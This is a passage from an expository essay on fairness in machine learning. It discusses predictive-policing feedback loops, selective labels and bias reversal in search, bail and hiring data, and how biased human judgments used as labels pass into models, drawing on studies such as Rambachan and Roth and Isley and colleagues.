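| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in the first district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but the table shows that it stays small unless discoveries make up most of the data. A loop is therefore a much greater danger in forecasting drug offences than in forecasting burglary.

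Reports also remove the effect of the starting counts. In another comparison, the researchers paired the busiest Oakland district with a randomly chosen one that had only seven incidents on file. At the start, the busiest district would get 99 percent of the patrols, although its true share of the crime was 61.0 percent. With half the weight on reports, its share of patrols eventually settles at 65.9 percent, only 4.9 points above its share of the crime.

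All these figures are based on residents of both districts reporting crime equally well. Where they don't, as in Bogotá, reports lead police to divide patrols wrongly between districts, and the crimes those patrols discover can then make the division even less accurate.

### Throwing away some of the discoveries

If officers spend 90 percent of their time in district A and 10 percent in district B, they will discover nine times as many incidents in A even when the districts are identical. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding incidents in proportion to how often police visit the district. They discard each incident discovered in A with a probability of 90 percent, and each one discovered in B with a probability of 10 percent.

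Suppose officers make 100 discoveries, 90 of them in A and 10 in B. After the discarding, about nine remain from each, which correctly indicates equal crime rates. In general, if A gets a share x of the patrols, the expected number of new balls for A is proportional to

x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x),

and for B it is proportional to

(1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x.

Both contain x(1 − x), which cancels in the comparison and leaves only the ratio of the crime rates. The rule is easy to apply in the urn. After a discovery, one draws a second ball and adds a new ball for the discovery only if the second ball has the other colour. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people their sampling method was more likely to select. Reported incidents do not need to be discarded in this way, because they do not depend on where the officer went.

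A police department could apply this rule without changing its forecasting software, since the rule only filters the data that go in. The researchers tried it on PredPol in simulations lasting a year. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from one run to the next and did not settle at the right split. The filtered forecasts hovered around the right split but remained noisy, partly because the method discards so much data (82 of 100 discoveries in the example above).

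The correction requires records of which incidents officers discovered, which ones residents reported, and where patrols went. In the simulations, officers always went where the program sent them, so its forecasts could serve as a patrol log. Real officers may ignore the forecasts, and the correction would then discard too many incidents from some places and too few from others.

A harder problem is that the filter can correct for how often police visit a district but not for what officers do there, so unequal treatment stays in the data. Suppose two districts have the same rate of drug use, but police search twice as many people per visit in district A and so find twice as many drugs. Even with the filter, A will get two-thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries do not track the true crime rate.

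### Three hundred days in Baltimore

A two-colour urn model leaves out most of what happens in a city, including seasonal changes in reported crime and the division of many officers among many neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of policing there, starting in January 2019. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to the areas where past crimes were densest. They tested two versions of the hot-spot map, one based on a month of data and the other on a year or more.

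Each method was tried in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes in the data (all types or aggravated assaults only) and whether residents reported any crimes. When they did, each crime had a 40 percent chance of being reported. In the settings without resident reports, the program received data only on crimes that the simulated officers detected.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's patrols detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six of them, PredPol also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But it deteriorated faster than hot-spot policing on most measures. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month hot-spot map and three under the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was detecting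 the most crime in six settings. A city that tested these methods for a few months might therefore choose one that would perform worse after a few years.

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and places such as Mount Vernon and Canton received a larger share of the police than of the crime. A feedback loop can magnify any concentration of incidents in the data, and does not inherently favour one racial group. In Baltimore the concentration moved over time, and in some runs the racial gap shrank for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods towards the other's.

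These results are more realistic than the urn's in some ways and less so in others. The simulation treated the police database as a complete list of crimes, so if Baltimore's police had recorded crime more thoroughly in Black neighbourhoods, patrols that matched the database would have looked fair. Lum and Isaac could look for that kind of error because they had a separate estimate of drug use. The Baltimore simulation also assumed that one officer in a neighbourhood detects half the crimes there, two detect three-quarters and five detect 97 percent. Once a neighbourhood has a few officers, sending more adds little to the record, which weakens the loop. In the urn, doubling the visits doubles the discoveries. Neither model allows patrols to deter crime.

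### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, in each of three divisions, the program and a human analyst each marked 20 squares on a map, and officers received one of the two maps at random. They did not know whether the program or the analyst had made it. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later compared arrests on days when officers used the program's map with arrests on days when they used the analyst's, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders.

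The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between analyst days and program days. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 66.4 percent of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on analyst days and 67.3 percent on program days. Arrests inside the target squares roughly doubled on program days, but reported crime was also much higher in the squares the program chose. Arrests per crime were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and lower in the third.

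The trial is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to PredPol's did not immediately change whom the police arrested. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not show that the arrests were fair under either map. It also had little chance of detecting a long-run feedback loop.

Program days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions. If patrols on program days had skewed the crime records, the analysts would have worked from those skewed records the next morning, and the comparison would not have shown the damage. The trial was also short, lasting between 167 and 239 days in each division. The program used a full year of data, so even at the end many of the records dated from before the trial. Finally, the program received only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Drug arrests in target squares never entered its data, which removed the main way a patrol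 could influence the next forecast.

That last point limits the trial as a test for loops, but it also suggests that departments should keep officers' discoveries out of the data, which largely avoids the loop in the urn model. Doing so may create the opposite kind of loop. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols following the program's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent, although according to the later paper, the figures are too imprecise to show that the program outperformed the analysts. If patrols do prevent burglaries, the places they visit will produce fewer reports, and the forecasts will gradually move elsewhere. Those places would then look safer in the data than they would be without the police.

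### Forecasts and patrols in 38 places

The Markup provides the broadest view of PredPol's recommendations in practice. Gizmodo had found millions of the company's forecasts on an unsecured server, and the two news sites obtained 5.9 million usable ones for 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. In 32 of the 38, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28, the neighbourhoods with the fewest forecasts had a higher proportion of white residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. MacDonald said this was because people in the heavily targeted areas reported more crime.

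We can't tell from the forecasts alone whether that is right, because unequal monitoring, a feedback loop and a real difference in crime could all produce the same map. Showing a loop would require evidence that officers followed the forecasts, found additional crimes as a result, and fed those crimes back into the program. To check the first two steps, The Markup requested records from dozens of agencies, most of which refused. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods did have more arrests per resident. But arrests in a target area were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the records showed officers responding to fewer than 2 percent of the forecasts, though the records may be incomplete. If officers really ignored nearly all of the forecasts, no loop could have started there.

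None of these field studies observed a runaway loop. Ensign and colleagues write that such systems "have been empirically shown to be susceptible" to one, but the evidence they cite is Lum and Isaac's simulation. Lum and Isaac do mention a real system, Google Flu Trends, that seems to have spoiled its own data. It estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, and it overestimated the number of cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related queries to users who did not have flu. Unlike forecasts in predictive policing, however, its estimates did not determine which data were collected next.

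The case for a runaway loop in policing therefore rests on mathematics and simulation. It is strong for a program that learns mainly from what patrols discover and whose forecasts officers follow, but weak for one that uses burglary reports. The failure to find a loop in the field is not very reassuring, since the trial was poorly suited to detecting one and most departments withheld the records that might have revealed it.

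### Predictive policing in 2026

The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Police still use forecasting software from other suppliers, such as ResourceRouter, which directs patrols and is made by the American company SoundThinking. SoundThinking says that adoption has more than doubled, and it quotes the police chief of East Chicago, Indiana, who credits the software with helping to make up for the loss of 45 percent of the department's staff. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public catalogue of police technology, lists the Rocky Mount Police Department in North Carolina and the Worcester Police Department in Massachusetts as users. In Britain, West Midlands Police has a model that predicts knife crime, which *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites as a deployed system.

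These examples do not show how many police forces use such tools, and the term "predictive policing" is not always used consistently. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, distinguishes forecasts about places, such as PredPol's, from forecasts about individuals. A recent American programme is of the second kind. According to Techdirt's coverage of an investigation by 404 Media in September 2026, Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

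A feedback loop could form here even without a map. If the results of those searches go back into the analysis, the new data will cover only what police found in the cars they stopped, with no information about the cars they let pass.

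## Selective labels: when biased selection can reverse the bias

Data have selective labels when outcomes are known only for the cases an earlier decision-maker selected. Police learn what is in a car only if they search it, and a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one. An employer sees how well an applicant works only after hiring them. A court learns whether a defendant would miss trial or be rearrested only if a judge releases them before trial.

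These gaps would do little harm if they were random. A bank that granted loans by lottery would have fewer cases to learn from, but its borrowers would resemble the people it turned away. Loan officers instead choose applicants they expect to repay, so the selection depends on a guess about the same outcome the model will later predict. That guess may draw on things nobody wrote down, such as how an applicant came across in person, so of two applicants with identical files, only the more promising one may end up in the data.

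In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth prove that when the selection is prejudiced, under certain conditions, the more prejudiced the people who produced the data were against a group, the better a model trained on those data treats that group. They call this *bias reversal*, as opposed to the *bias inheritance* that the slogan "bias in, bias out" predicts, in which prejudice in the data makes the model harsher on the group.

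### The argument for reversal

Rambachan and Roth consider police officers deciding whether to search pedestrians for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. Their argument has three premises:

1. The data show whether a person was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them.
2. Officers search one group on weaker suspicion. They search most people if the chance of finding something is at least c, but members of the disfavoured group if it is at least c − τ. The larger τ is, the more biased the officers are.
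3. Officers respond to signals that the data omit, such as a pedestrian's behaviour.

Now train a model to predict finds, using only the people whom officers searched. For people with a given record (the same age, sex, location and so on), it will learn

predicted risk = average risk of everyone with that record + extra risk among those searched.

Officers use unrecorded signals to pick the people who look most suspicious, so the model overestimates the risk of everyone else with the same record. When officers lower their threshold for one group, they also search members who look less suspicious, and the overestimate for that group shrinks. If they search the whole group, it disappears. The group's predicted risk falls as officers become more biased against it, while predictions for the other group stay the same.

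The result compares predictions for the same group under more and less biased officers. It does not guarantee that the model will rate that group as safer than another, or that the model's predictions will be fair.

### Three things a model could predict

Suppose groups A and B each have 200 people with identical records. In each group, 100 people look calm, and 5 percent of them carry contraband. The other 100 look nervous, and 25 percent of those carry it. The true rate is therefore 15 percent in both groups. Officers notice who is nervous but don't record it. They search only the nervous people in group A but everyone in group B.

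A developer could train a model on any of three targets:

| What the model predicts | Training data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | 25% | 15% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting unsearched people as clean | Everyone | 12.5% | 15% |

Officers find contraband on 25 of the 100 people they search in group A and 30 of the 200 they search in group B, so B, the over-searched group, looks safer. If officers had treated B as they treated A, B's predicted risk would also have been 25 percent. If they had searched all of B's nervous people and half of its calm ones, it would have been about 18 percent.

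If police then searched everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20 percent, they would search all of group A and nobody in group B. This would be unfair to group A, because the model overestimates its risk. The model's predictions are accurate for group B, whose members had all been searched.

A model trained to predict whom officers search copies their double standard, much as the program at St George's copied the selection panel. A model trained with unsearched people counted as clean also inherits the bias, because the five calm people in group A who were carrying something are labeled clean, much as disparate censorship hides illness in untested patients. The officers' bias changes the labels in both cases, but in a model trained only on searched people to predict whether a search finds something, it changes only who is in the training data.

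### When prejudice leaves fewer labels

In hiring, lending and bail, prejudice removes people from the data instead of adding them. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups interview well, and 80 percent of those would do the job well, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Managers hire everyone from group A but only the good interviewees from group B. A model of job performance trained on the people hired will predict success for 60 percent of A and 80 percent of B, although the true figure for both is 60 percent. Again the model favours the group that faced discrimination. A model of whom managers hire would instead favour A, with 100 percent for A and 50 percent for B, as would one that counted rejected applicants as failures, with 60 and 40 percent.

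Prejudiced searches made predictions more accurate for the people they targeted, but prejudiced hiring makes predictions less accurate for its targets, with errors that favour them. Conversely, if managers lower the bar to help a group, a model of performance among those hired will tend to rate that group lower.

### A simulation with stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tried out their argument on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped and sometimes searched people on the street. The data cover more than 4 million stops between 2008 and 2013, with over 350,000 searches. The researchers kept only the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white people, then treated some of them as if they had never happened. The simulation had three steps:

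1. They used one part of the data to estimate the chance that a search would find contraband, given the person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop.
2. In the other part, they kept searches whose estimated chance was above a threshold and hid the results of the rest. They set a lower threshold for Black people to create bias. Half of the searches always remained, but the share of these that involved Black people ranged from 80 to 95 percent.
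3. They trained new models on each version of the data without the officer's stated reason, which stood in for the signals that data usually omit.

As the simulated bias increased, the model trained to predict finds among the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while the models trained on the other two targets put more there.

The simulation shows that the effect can persist in a realistic dataset with many features. The researchers created the bias themselves by lowering a threshold, as their second premise requires, so the simulation does not show that real bias in New York's police took this form.

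### False records and hidden group membership

The argument assumes that officers record the results of searches correctly. Richardson and colleagues described New York officers who planted drugs on innocent people. Suppose officers in the example falsely record a find on 20 of the 170 innocent people they search in group B. The file then lists 50 finds in 200 searches, or 25 percent, the same as for group A, and the reversal disappears. With more false records, the model would inherit the officers' bias. The reversal would also disappear if officers instead overlooked contraband on 10 of the 25 carriers they search in group A, because A's recorded rate would fall to 15 percent, the same as B's.

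Checking a model's accuracy may not expose false records. When Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the COMPAS data, one type of model's accuracy score rose from 0.67 to 0.68. The score fell to 0.58 only when they changed four-fifths of those labels. Guessing would score 0.5.

If the model isn't given group membership, the result depends on how well other features reveal it. If they reveal it perfectly, nothing changes. In the example they reveal nothing, so the model has to pool the data. With 55 carriers in 300 searches, it predicts about 18 percent for everyone and neither reverses nor inherits the bias.

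Partial information about group membership can shift predictions in an unexpected direction. Suppose most of group A live in one district and most of group B in another, and biased officers make their extra searches of B's members mainly in A's district. These searches find little, which lowers the district's predicted risk and mostly benefits members of group A. Rambachan and Roth point out that letting a model use race may therefore reduce discrimination in some cases. When the labels themselves are biased, however, a model is more likely to inherit the bias if its inputs reveal group membership, as *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows.

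### Stereotypes and errors

Officers who dislike a group may search its members on weaker suspicion, which economists call taste-based discrimination. A mistaken belief could lead to the same behaviour. If officers overestimate the risk of everyone in group B by 15 percentage points, they will search the same people as officers who lower their search threshold for the group by 15 points, so the reversal still occurs. It also occurs when officers make random errors of judgement, provided the errors are unrelated to who is carrying contraband and some technical conditions hold.

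The bias reverses only if the extra people searched are less likely to carry contraband than those officers would have searched anyway. Searches based on a stereotype may not meet this condition. Suppose officers treat nervousness as a sign of guilt in group B but excuse it in group A, whose members they search at random. The model will then learn a risk of 25 percent for B and 15 percent for A, even though the groups are identical. It inherits the bias even though the search results it is trained on are accurate. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are more error-prone for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

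According to the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), it is difficult but sometimes possible to tell whether real decisions reflect preferences or errors. Rambachan later studied 758,027 bail decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the study's finding that at least 32 percent of judges made decisions "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", which roughly means that stable preferences and accurate beliefs about risk could not together explain their choices. The simplest version of the reversal argument assumes that decision-makers judge risk correctly and differ only in their thresholds, so it describes many judges poorly.

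### Cases that nobody selects

The third premise fails if the data contain everything that officers act on. Suppose officers in the example recorded who was nervous. The model would then correctly predict 25 percent for nervous people in both groups and 5 percent for calm people in group B. It would have no data on calm people in group A, because officers never searched any.

Survey statisticians would give more weight to the kinds of people whom officers seldom search, but this cannot help with a kind of person whom officers never search. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such gaps are common. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so records of released defendants may contain no information about them.

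They propose using the experts' agreement to fill these gaps. A first model estimates how likely the experts were to select each case. If the chance is below, say, 5 percent, the developer assumes the experts were right to pass over the case and labels it accordingly. The prediction model then trains on these cases and the ones with known outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, and the model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The method made little difference to overall performance, partly because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. The researchers then altered the data so that workers correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained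 only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal the problem.

The method works only if experts agree because they are right. In the search example, it would label every calm person in group A as clean, since officers never search them. The officers' double standard would pass into the labels, and calm people would have a predicted risk of 0 percent in A and 5 percent in B. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared biases for future work.

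### Bail in New York

Bail is a natural place to look for bias reversal because judges see defendants in person, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* notes that a defendant's demeanour may influence them. It summarises a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They estimated that following such predictions could reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Bias reversal could have contributed to the smaller disparities, but a model that was more consistent or less prejudiced than the judges could also have produced them.

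To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimated this from 595,186 New York City cases between 2008 and 2013. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each court and period, so different judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. If a judge had released everyone, that judge's cases would have shown the misconduct rate for all defendants, where misconduct means missing court or being rearrested. No judge did that, but some released 85 percent or more. The researchers therefore measured how misconduct among released defendants varied between stricter and more lenient judges, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent.

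They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would engage in misconduct if released. In a later paper, the same researchers report that the rates among defendants whom judges actually released were 27 and 34 percent. Selection therefore narrowed the racial gap from about nine points to seven, as expected under reversal. This supports reversal only weakly, because judges could also narrow the gap by detaining people with worse criminal records, without using any unrecorded signals.

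The model's recommendations still disadvantaged Black defendants, despite the narrower gap. The researchers trained the model on released defendants, without using race as an input, and set it to recommend release for 73 percent of all defendants, the city's actual rate. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points less often for Black defendants than for white ones. Measuring this difference only among released defendants would have understated it by 1.2 percentage points.

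Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, looked for the source of the difference. A simpler model, again trained on released defendants, scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher for risk than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the model's mean squared error by about 12.5 percent but hardly changed the racial gap, most of which came from the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In these data, any reversal caused by selection was too weak to offset the bias in criminal histories.

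The comparison's accuracy depends on its definition of misconduct, which includes rearrest. If police watch Black defendants more closely after release, some of the estimated difference in misconduct reflects unequal monitoring. Comparing strict and lenient judges cannot remove this distortion.

Recent work on selective labels has mostly addressed how to cope with the missing outcomes. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) discusses new ways to evaluate models using data from the decisions the models are meant to improve. In *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025) correct for unrecorded factors that affect both selection and outcome, and apply their method to American police data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what researchers can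 learn from such incomplete data about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### Job interviews

A study of 88,666 applications to a large American company found evidence against the hiring version of the argument. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) trained a model on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whom the company would hire, then used it to choose which later applicants to interview. If recruiters had held Black and Hispanic applicants to a higher standard, and had judged them partly on qualities missing from the data, the model should have rated them favourably. But Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of the later applicants, 9.4 percent of those recruiters interviewed, and 4.2 percent of those the model chose.

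The third premise seems to have failed. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the information in the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been good at spotting unrecorded talent, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. The study therefore found no sign that recruiters were selecting for unrecorded talent, and it gives no reason to expect a reversal.

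The label may also have been biased, because managers decided whom to hire. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their results as a test of whether a model can improve the company's choices by the company's own standards. They chose not to predict recruiters' decisions or to count applicants without an interview as failures. Both of those targets inherit bias in the search example.

Women's share of interviews rose from 34 percent under the recruiters to 41 percent under the model. The same training data and target therefore produced opposite changes for women and for Black and Hispanic applicants.

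Li and colleagues also tested a model that gave applicants a bonus if their characteristics were unusual in the training data, so that the company would interview some people it had little evidence about and learn from the results. This raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to 24.3 percent. An estimated 27 percent of the applicants it chose would have been hired, compared with 32 percent for the ordinary model and 10 percent for the recruiters. These estimates rely on the assumption that applicants who were never interviewed had the same prospects as interviewed applicants with similar files, which is plausible here because the recruiters had so little other information.

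## Human judgments used as labels

Some labels are people's judgments, such as a hiring decision, an admissions score, a rating of a post as offensive, or a preference for one chatbot answer over another. Whether a search found a weapon or a patient has heart disease is a fact, whatever the records show, but nobody has a separate list of the truly best applicants or offensive posts to check these judgments against. Even managers who have watched someone work may disagree about what counts as working well.

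A model trained on such verdicts can inherit the judges' bias, much as the program at St George's did. How much it inherits depends partly on its inputs. Calvin Isley, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel derive a formula for this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*.

### How much of the bias gets through

The formula uses a measure borrowed from studies of employers, in which researchers send out job applications that are identical except for signs of the applicant's group. To test a model this way, researchers write two versions of each application, one that appears to come from a man and another from a woman. The model's *audit bias* is the average difference between its predictions for the two versions. A positive number means the model favours men.

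Suppose every recorded score is a fair score plus a distortion, and the distortion depends only on the applicant's gender and on chance. It averages βₘ for men and β_f for women. A model that predicts recorded scores as well as its inputs allow will learn

prediction = expected fair score + expected distortion.

The model isn't told the applicant's gender, but the inputs give clues. Let π be the probability that an application with those inputs came from a man. Then

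expected distortion = β_f + (βₘ − β_f) × π.

Changing the signs of gender in an application changes π but leaves β_f alone. The audit bias is therefore

audit bias = audit bias under fair labels + (βₘ − β_f) × average change in π.

A model's bias equals the bias it would have had with fair labels, plus the gap the judges put into the labels multiplied by the change in π, which measures how well the inputs reveal gender. If they reveal it perfectly, the change is 1 and the model passes on the whole gap. If changing the signs of gender gives the model no information about gender, the change is 0 and the audit finds none of the judges' bias.

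### An experiment with admissions scores

Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as fair, then raised men's scores by a random amount averaging b points and lowered women's scores in the same way, which created an average gap of 2b.

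The researchers converted the CVs, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and trained a model to predict the altered scores from these embeddings. The inputs did not include a field for gender. For the audit, the researchers used a language model to change pronouns, titles, family words such as "son", and fraternity or sorority memberships. They also gave each applicant the name of a past applicant from the same country.

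Changing these signs moved the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91 on average. With unaltered labels the model favoured women by 0.64 points, although the uncertainty was almost as large, at 0.56 either way. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

audit bias ≈ −0.64 + 2b × 0.91.

If b is 1, the labels are one point higher for men and one point lower for women, a gap of two points. The model reproduces 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points of that gap. Subtracting the 0.64 points in women's favour leaves 1.18, so the same application scores about 1.2 points higher when it seems to come from a man.

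| b | Gap added to the labels | Audit bias by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.91 |

The measured audit bias broadly followed these predictions. The researchers also calculated whom the programme would admit if it took the model's top-ranked fifth of applicants. The share of women fell steeply as b rose, and almost no women got in when b reached 2.5. The admitted class also became weaker by the officers' original scores, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

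In the row for b = 0.35, the labels favour men by 0.7 points, but the model's original tilt towards women cancels this out, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with the model.

How well the inputs reveal gender depends on the software that makes the embeddings. With a different embedding model, the change in π was 0.67 instead of 0.91, so each extra point of b added 1.34 points to the audit bias instead of 1.82. Experiments with altered labels by Ceccon and colleagues show roughly how much this can matter. When they switched all the women's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones in an income dataset whose features revealed gender very well, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women whom the model recognised widened from 8 to 55 percentage points. In an employment dataset whose features gave only weak clues to ethnicity, the same treatment widened the ethnic gap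 from 5 to 9 points.

### Amazon's recruitment tool

The 0.64 points in women's favour came from a model trained on unaltered labels. Among applicants with similar qualifications, the officers' scores were 0.17 points higher for men, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The officers may still have favoured women, but Isley and colleagues think missing information is a likelier cause. If women tend to have more experience in public service, which officers value but the embeddings capture poorly, a model can improve its predictions by giving extra points for signs that an applicant is a woman, even if nobody who produced the labels was biased.

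The same mechanism might explain the best-known failure of a hiring model. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, describes programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. A team at Amazon started building them in 2014 and made 500 models for particular jobs and places, using ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

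Amazon's models could have learned to penalise words such as "women's" from either biased or fair hiring decisions. The usual explanation is that Amazon's recruiters had favoured men, so the labels were biased and the models used such words to identify whom to mark down. But the same penalty could have arisen if Amazon had hired people for their programming experience, male applicants had more of it on average, and the models measured it badly. The word "women's" would then predict rejection because it was correlated with less experience, and the models would mark down even women who had plenty.

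A shortage of women in the data does not by itself explain the penalty. If Amazon had hired 100 of 1,000 male applicants and 10 of 100 female applicants, both groups would have had a 10% hiring rate, and the data would have given a model that predicted hiring no basis for penalising either. The shortage would matter if the models rated applicants by their resemblance to earlier applicants, but Dastin does not specify exactly what the models predicted.

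Giving the models better information about experience could separate the explanations. A penalty due to missing information would shrink, while one due to biased decisions would remain as long as the CVs revealed gender. Amazon has not released the data, so outsiders cannot run this test. Dastin's sources said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. This suggests that the models missed much of what mattered in a candidate, which makes the missing-information explanation plausible but does not rule out bias in the recruiters' decisions.

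Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Hiding gender from the model

Before Amazon abandoned its programs, it edited them to be neutral to the terms they had penalised. Isley and colleagues tested a much more thorough version, called *redaction*. They replaced names, pronouns and other signs of gender with neutral wording before making the embeddings. A model trained on the result could still predict applicants' gender with an AUC of 81.3 percent.

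The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that, given a man and a woman picked at random, the model rates the man as more likely to be male. Guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect model 100 percent. Redaction lowered the AUC from 99.6 percent, but the model still got about four pairs in five right. It relied on faint statistical patterns spread through the text, which nobody can list and delete.

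Redaction guarantees an audit bias of zero, because it turns the male and female versions of an application into the same document. Real men and women submit different documents, though. Suppose half the applicants are men, and after redaction a man's application looks 65 percent likely to be a man's, on average, while a woman's looks 35 percent likely. If b is 1, the model will pass the audit but still add 2 × 0.30, or 0.6 points, to the average difference between its predictions for men and women.

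*Orthogonalisation* instead adjusts the embeddings until they carry no information about gender. If this worked perfectly, any selection based on the embeddings would choose men and women at equal rates, which is unfair when one group is stronger. If women were half the applicants but 60 percent of the best ones, they would still get only half the places. Isley and colleagues note that this may count as illegal gender balancing in the United States. They tested a partial version, which removed only the correlation between gender and each number in the embeddings, and found that a moderate audit bias remained.

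Another method, *marginalisation*, scores the male and female versions of every application and averages the two. This also guarantees an audit bias of zero, but it unjustly penalised female applicants because it removed the 0.64 points that had apparently made up for missing information about women.

### Choosing what the model sees

Isley and colleagues asked the admissions staff what information a model should use, instead of deciding what to hide from it. Together they drew up a rubric of 396 criteria. Of these, 335 came from transcripts (the grade in microeconomics, for example), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. A language model scored every application on these criteria, and the prediction model received the scores in place of the embeddings.

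The AUC for predicting gender fell to 61.7 percent, and the audit bias stayed close to zero for every value of b. Of the methods compared, this one admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

A developer following normal practice might still have rejected the model without embeddings. When b was large, models with embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately, and only the original scores showed that they were worse at finding good applicants. Outside an experiment, a developer has only the biased labels. The embeddings had helped the models predict both merit and bias, the same problem that led Zanger-Tishler and colleagues to advise withholding a defendant's neighbourhood.

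The experiment favored the rubric in some ways. The researchers based it on the guide that officers used to score applicants, so it was likely to predict the officers' scores well. They partly addressed this by repeating the test with the first-year grades of enrolled students instead of admissions scores, and the rubric did better there too. The artificial bias was also simple, since it lowered every woman's score by the same amount on average.

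The rubric worked less well when the bias was tied to a legitimate criterion. In another test, the researchers raised the scores of applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The audit bias stayed near zero, but as the bonus grew, the quality of the admitted class declined and eventually fell below that of the class chosen from embeddings. Degree subject was one of the rubric's criteria, so the model learned to overvalue it.

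A criterion can also bring in bias from people other than the rater. If recommenders praise men more warmly than equally good women, a score for the strength of their praise will pass that bias on to the model. A rubric that leaves out group membership prevents raters from considering it even where doing so may be justified, such as when it helps doctors predict a patient's risk.

### Who decides what is offensive

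Admissions officers share a scoring guide and can read an applicant's whole file, but the annotators who label posts for automated moderation often see a few words with no information about the author.

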